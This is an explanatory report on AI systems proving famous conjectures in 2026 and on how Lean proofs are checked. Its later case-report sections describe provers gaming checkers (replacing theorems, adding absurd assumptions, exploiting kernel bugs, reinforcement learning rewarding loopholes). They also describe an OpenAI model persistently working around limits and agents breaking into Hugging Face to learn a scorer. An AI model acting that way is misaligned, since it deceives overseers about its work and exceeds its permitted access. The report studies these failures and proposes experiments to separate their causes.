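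In October one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that confines the zeros to a narrower band around the line. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the proof would have earned a human an immediate Fields Medal, Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found that it combined many ideas people had already toyed with. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

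Alpöge says that project began on the day of OpenAI's October release. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese summary of his timeline, reports that he and Claude were still trying various methods on 20 October. They made the breakthrough on 15 November, when they combined several techniques, and had a proof of a more general version a day later.

Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 10 points. Testing for repeated zeros requires calculus, and nobody knew of an equivalent for whole numbers.

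Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which replaces one repeat. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reprints much of the letter in which Alpöge credits Claude with finding the right length for the chain. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the length is √X, so for primes up to a million the chain would have about 1,000 links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Hindustan Times reported that he also admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

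This account comes from one participant, who works for Anthropic. It gives much more detail about who had which idea than about how Claude organised its work. The August account is therefore better evidence about delegation, although the November theorem is far more important.

Outsiders checked the proof in unusual detail. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements:

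- The statement has to be right. It is a definition already in Mathlib, which specialists had reviewed.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checkers accepted an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

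Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. One checker, con-leche, processed the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

The proof checker con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner wrote it after AI models had helped people find several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he had not seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

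By early December no human fully understood the argument. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, whose rules predate such AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo, who works without AI, has a separate 940-page draft proof, but he says it has many problems and is far from ready.

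### A research assistant and tests that count failures

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician leaves more of the direction to people. It searches the literature, does tedious intermediate calculations and asks a human for advice when it reaches a dead end. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used it on an open problem in group theory. The system produced a proof and found a gap in it, and Lackenby filled the gap, according to e15. The system makes a useful decision about its own work when it recognises that it is stuck and asks for help, but it depends on the mathematician for the next idea.

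Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures, but a test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget includes them. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, or about 3 per cent. On a separate Epoch AI list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the second solution had just come at the start of August, and no system had solved any problem in the two hardest categories, The Decoder reported.

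These low scores are consistent with the September and October results. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than Astra and spent millions of dollars on one group of problems. But the scores show that a list of successes can be misleading, because a model that solves 3 per cent of open problems will still produce many announcements if someone gives it thousands of problems.

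### Who did the planning?

The division of labour differed between the four best-documented projects:

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | Who found the decisive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI, as one of a collection | The model | The model |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | Agents, with staff assigning versions and passing on ideas | Agents, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
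| Zeros of the zeta function | Sumner, who asked for the full hypothesis | Claude | Claude, combining earlier papers |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge | Largely Claude, by his account |

People chose the problem every time. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. A colleague had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Claude's result about the zeros comes closest to an exception, because Sumner had asked for a proof of the full hypothesis and Claude solved a related problem instead.

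Delegation goes beyond exploring proof states. To give a subagent a useful job, Claude needs some idea of what the subagent will do with its instructions, and a subagent is a running program, not a mathematical object. Searching 54 papers for an earlier proof goes a little further, because whether a result is new depends on what people have published, which Lean can't check. Claude chose these actions partly for what they would reveal about the world, so this is planning over real-world outcomes on a very small scale. The actions stayed close to the task Sumner had given it.

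There is less evidence of a lasting goal. When its 650 ideas had failed, Claude needed a person to tell it to carry on. An agent with a strong goal of its own might have continued without encouragement, but it might also have stopped if it thought success was very unlikely. Anthropic suggests Claude stopped because it had learned from its training to be sceptical about such problems. In OpenAI's project, the agents kept working for days, but people and programs kept supplying the goal. Staff restarted the agents with new prompts, moved them between problems and replaced the model underneath them partway through.

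OpenAI's staff also controlled the main resource, computing power. More of it probably did help with the proof, as in the old thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, but the agents didn't have to acquire it because their developers reassigned it to them when the Euler result came in. A project like this doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had needed more computers and had some way to get them.

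These projects do not show that hard mathematics needs delegation, since the unit-distance model succeeded without it. OpenAI could test whether the 10,000 agents needed to cooperate by giving the same model the same number of tokens on Navier–Stokes in separate runs, with no messages between them. This would be an ablation like the ones on AlphaGeometry, but it would cost millions of dollars, and the agents would have to start without the published proof.

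The research results are much harder to interpret than AlphaGeometry's, because OpenAI's agents and Claude had broad knowledge of the world and used tools as well as reasoning. The best-documented multi-agent projects involved limited agentic planning, and we can't tell how much of their success depended on it.

### How people read the Riemann proof

The proof came much sooner than most forecasters expected. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted it would come in 2035. In October, Terence Tao had suggested that it needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. But he was right about the broader trend, predicting in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some famous ones.

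thezvi reprints a response from Yudkowsky, who was alarmed. He said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Before this, he thought, it was reasonable to ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade, though the same production line might soon reach it. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

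Unlike Yudkowsky's 2021 argument, this one doesn't depend on Claude having planned over outcomes or having goals. A system without goals could still speed up AI research, and the danger would then come from the systems that research produced. The argument does depend on how much of AI research has a definite test. A researcher can measure in minutes whether a program runs faster. Finding out whether a new training method makes a large model more capable can take a long and expensive run, and there is no agreed test for whether the model is safe. If the untestable parts are what hold AI research back, skill at proofs will speed it up much less than Yudkowsky fears.

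The newsletter Understanding AI takes his view seriously but considers it equally possible that the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would not be surprising, since a wedding has no verifier and the organiser can't run it 650 times to see what goes wrong.

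OpenAI's unit-distance model doesn't settle the dispute over whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at everything else. The company says the model had no special training for mathematics, which suggests only that general training can produce mathematical skill. Researchers could test the disputed claim by training a model further on proofs alone and measuring whether it improved at tasks with slow and uncertain feedback.

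In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, six weeks before the Riemann proof, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people as they explore mathematics but aren't the destination. The failed attempts and partial results along the way can be worth more than the solution, and people may miss out on them if a machine goes straight to the answer. The Indian Express reported that he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics.

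Timothy Gowers also worries that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, mathematics could grow enormously while nobody really understands it. The Riemann proof is already one that people can trust but not explain.

In June, before any of the Millennium results, Tao imagined large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Willison (2026). The Riemann project only partly fits that description. Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude's choice of √X for the length of the chain looks like a creative step, and Alpöge is now doing some of the slower work, trying to understand the argument well enough to write it up properly. To do that, he has to predict which ideas other mathematicians will be able to follow and use. Claude's work in Lean did not require predicting how people would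 respond.

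## Case reports: flawed checks and models that act outside the task

Searching for a proof in Lean is harmless only if the statement in the file is the theorem people meant, the checker rejects invalid proofs, and the prover cannot act outside Lean. Each of these conditions has failed in practice.

### Statements that miss the theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a formal statement can be wrong without producing an error message. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set gives 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and accepts an easy theorem about 1/(n + 1), which is undefined under the textbook's definition.

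They also prove that no program can determine in every case whether a definition like this one picks out a number, even a program that could solve the halting problem (whether any given program eventually stops). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent a specialist from checking a particular statement, or a program from declining to translate when unsure.

Misstatements can affect a whole library. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta's paper claimed success on 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the system had apparently succeeded only on material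 that Mathlib already contained. These are comments on individual books rather than an audit of all 26. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, but those checks missed errors that experts found quickly.

A formal statement can also match a problem's official wording but miss the question mathematicians care about. The Navier–Stokes prize problem allows an outside force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole. The proof doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force, which is the case mathematicians care more about.

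The dispute over Yang–Mills theory is about the problem's official wording. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, points out that the official description excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit but reveals little about that limit. The post argues that OpenAI's result is a proof of this kind, although a committee of physicists had accepted it. Lean can't settle the dispute, because both sides can agree about what the code proves.

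### The Navier–Stokes code and the paper

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as a formalisation in Lean. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, reported that the two versions contain different arguments.

One mismatch is in a lemma about reversing a kind of differentiation. To bound the first m derivatives of the result, the paper assumes bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the Lean code assumes bounds on m + 5. The extra assumption makes the Lean version weaker. It arises because the code uses a series whose terms shrink like an inverse fourth power, where the paper uses an inverse third power.

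This difference is small, because the functions in the lemma are smooth and so always have a seventh derivative. But if another step in the paper depends on the sharper bound, the Lean code does not support that step.

The other mismatch goes further. It occurs in an argument that two supposed solutions of the same problem must be identical. Inside a region of size R, let B measure the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities, and let A measure how sharply that difference changes from place to place. Both versions put a limit on the same quantity, which involves pressure:

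paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1) × B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) × B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1) × (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) × B^(3/4)]

C is a constant that doesn't depend on R and may differ between the two formulas. If the two solutions are identical, A and B are 0, so the paper's limit is 0, while Lean's is C/R², which approaches 0 only as the region grows. The formulas aren't simple rewritings of each other, and the two versions use different methods to derive them.

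Mismatches like this result from how AI systems translate proofs. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, without checking whether the code still follows the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra produced a Lean proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, but this is no evidence that the user's proof was correct.

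They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, one proof has passed a proof checker and the other still needs human referees. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the theorem, but a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper can't rely on the Lean check.

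Early reports traced the paper's proof strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By mid-October, several groups reading the proof had told Scientific American that it increasingly appeared to take a different route, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of the magazine's reporting. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that OpenAI may have published the proof before understanding it.

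Hansen's team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy. When they then asked Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. This suggests that AI could make such comparisons much faster. But the team had already named the passage and expressed a concern about it in their questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many mismatches Astra would find unaided, or how many it would wrongly report in a faithful translation.

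### Proofs that Lean should have rejected

A bug in the checker can be more serious than a misstated theorem, because anyone who can prove one contradiction in Lean can prove any statement. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers released a fix within about an hour, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

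The developers had fixed another kernel bug six days before that release. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). That bug was less serious, because a program that could exploit it already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

Lean can also wrongly report a proof as correct when the kernel's rules are sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct. The fault was in a basic text-handling function and affected every stable version of Lean up to that point. In January, on the Lean community's forum, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) had discussed a different false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof got past some of the tools for rechecking proofs.

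None of these reports indicates how often false proofs pass checking in ordinary use. AI helps find bugs in Lean, which makes it safer over time, but a capable prover might also find a bug before the developers do.

### When training rewards a loophole

At least one prover has received credit for proofs that exploited a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that older versions of Lean could show success when a goal was still open. At least three solutions claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Removing them would lower the score on each benchmark by less than half a percentage point.

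*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* examines a similar attempt by the same model at a Putnam problem from 1997. The proof compiled, and it passed a scan for the placeholder `sorry`. The placeholder appeared only when the researchers used Lean to list the theorem's assumptions.

A model can produce such a proof by accident, but reinforcement learning can train it to do so regularly. Suppose a prover uses a loophole in 1 per cent of its attempts. On an easy theorem, where it finds a valid proof half the time, about 2 per cent of the accepted proofs are invalid. On a hard theorem, where it finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, about 99 per cent are invalid. If the developers train on every accepted proof, the proofs of hard theorems will mostly train the model to use the loophole.

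*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes three other kinds of cheating in Lean, which are possible only for a prover that writes whole files. The prover can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, make Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, or add an absurd assumption from which anything follows.

A prover can learn to cheat this way without planning over real-world outcomes or representing the checker, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward. The cheating does show that a prover learns to satisfy the check its developers built, which may differ from the one they intended. An agent that understands the checker could also look for a bug on purpose, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted.

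### Independent checkers and statement review

Developers can stop a prover from changing the theorem by fixing the statement in advance. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a system that stores a digital fingerprint of the theorem and accepts a proof only if it compiles, leaves the fingerprint unchanged and passes an audit of its assumptions. If the model runs out of time, the theorem stays unresolved. This guards against tampering and unauthorized assumptions, but it also preserves any mistake in the original statement.

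Using several independent checkers, as with the Riemann proof, reduces the risk from bugs, but a deliberate attack can still get past them. The checker nanoda didn't share the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof, but it had a different bug, which has since been fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both bugs. The kernel bug also worked against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

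So a second checker is excellent protection against a prover that makes random mistakes, but weaker protection against one that searches for flaws in checkers. Developers can also reduce the amount of software they have to trust. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns about a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and notes that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of contradictions. It recommends keeping Lean up to date, checking every proof's assumptions and using the strictest available verification during training.

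People still have to review the theorem's statement, which is often much easier than reviewing its proof, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Review is harder when the theorem needs new definitions, as with Yang–Mills theory, because a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. According to the Hindustan Times, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told mathematicians at the Royal Society in October that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

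### Strong mathematical models with tools

A better checker would not help if a model could act outside the proof. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the model behind the unit-distance disproof had persistently worked around limits placed on it on other tasks, and that the company had paused its use. That same month, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

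Persistence may explain both the mathematical success and the conduct. A model that gives up at the first obstacle won't settle a problem that has been open for decades. OpenAI designed the unit-distance model to work on its own for very long periods, and acknowledges that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. Its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. If a model treats a restriction like a failed lemma, as another obstacle to get around, then training it to solve harder problems could also make it harder to contain.

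thezvi takes roughly this view. He describes the conduct as an early form of instrumental convergence, in which the model's goals override its instructions and the user's obvious intentions. The Hugging Face incident fits this description in one respect, because knowing how a scorer works would help with almost any task that has one, much like the extra calls to Lean in the `more_time` example.

But OpenAI's account also supports a less sweeping explanation. In one example, the instructions attached to the task conflicted with the user's, and the model followed the wrong ones. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. Neither problem has anything to do with mathematics. The incidents also required tools that could affect other computer systems. AlphaProof searched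 for days on a single olympiad problem without any such incident, since its only tool was Lean.

On this explanation, the trouble came from giving a general model tools, unclear instructions and a lot of training on agent tasks, and its mathematical ability was incidental. thezvi finds it hard to believe that the model had simply forgotten it was supposed to stay within its limits, and thinks OpenAI's new safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the motive for them. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but it had changed both the model's training and its monitoring, so it is unclear which change mattered.

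### What could separate the explanations

Case reports can't distinguish between these explanations. The unit-distance model was better at mathematics than its predecessors, but it was also more persistent and built for longer tasks. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain why it behaved differently. OpenAI's report also describes only a selection of the detected incidents and doesn't give the total number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the conduct occurred.

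An experiment could vary only the training. Researchers would make four copies of one model and give three of them extra training, using the same amount of computing for each. They would then give all four copies the same tools and the same non-mathematical tasks, in a sealed environment where the easiest way to succeed breaks a clearly stated limit.

| Extra training | What it would mean if this copy broke limits more often than the untrained one |
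|---|---|
| None | This copy provides the comparison |
| Long proofs with a sound checker | Persistence learned in mathematics is enough to cause the conduct |
| Long proofs with a checker that has a known loophole | If the copy with the sound checker didn't change, rewarded cheating spreads beyond proofs |
| Long agent tasks without mathematics | Training on agent tasks is enough to cause the conduct |

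The copy with the faulty checker matters because the checks used in proof training sometimes have flaws. If training with a loophole in Lean can teach a model to exploit other checks, then mathematics training could contribute to models acting outside the task, even though hard thinking itself doesn't.

Researchers would need to run every task twice, once with consistent instructions and once with conflicting ones, to measure how much of the conduct comes from confusion. They would also have to confirm that each copy could break the limit if it had permission. Otherwise a copy trained only on proofs might look well behaved because it was bad at using the tools.

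OpenAI could make a cheaper comparison with models it already has by giving the unit-distance model the same open problems, with equal computing power, before and after the training that made it better at following instructions. If the later version solved as many, the persistence that mathematics needs would be separable from the disregard for limits. If it solved noticeably fewer, the two would look more closely connected, although the extra training might also have weakened the model in some unrelated way. OpenAI's report gives no mathematical results for the later version.
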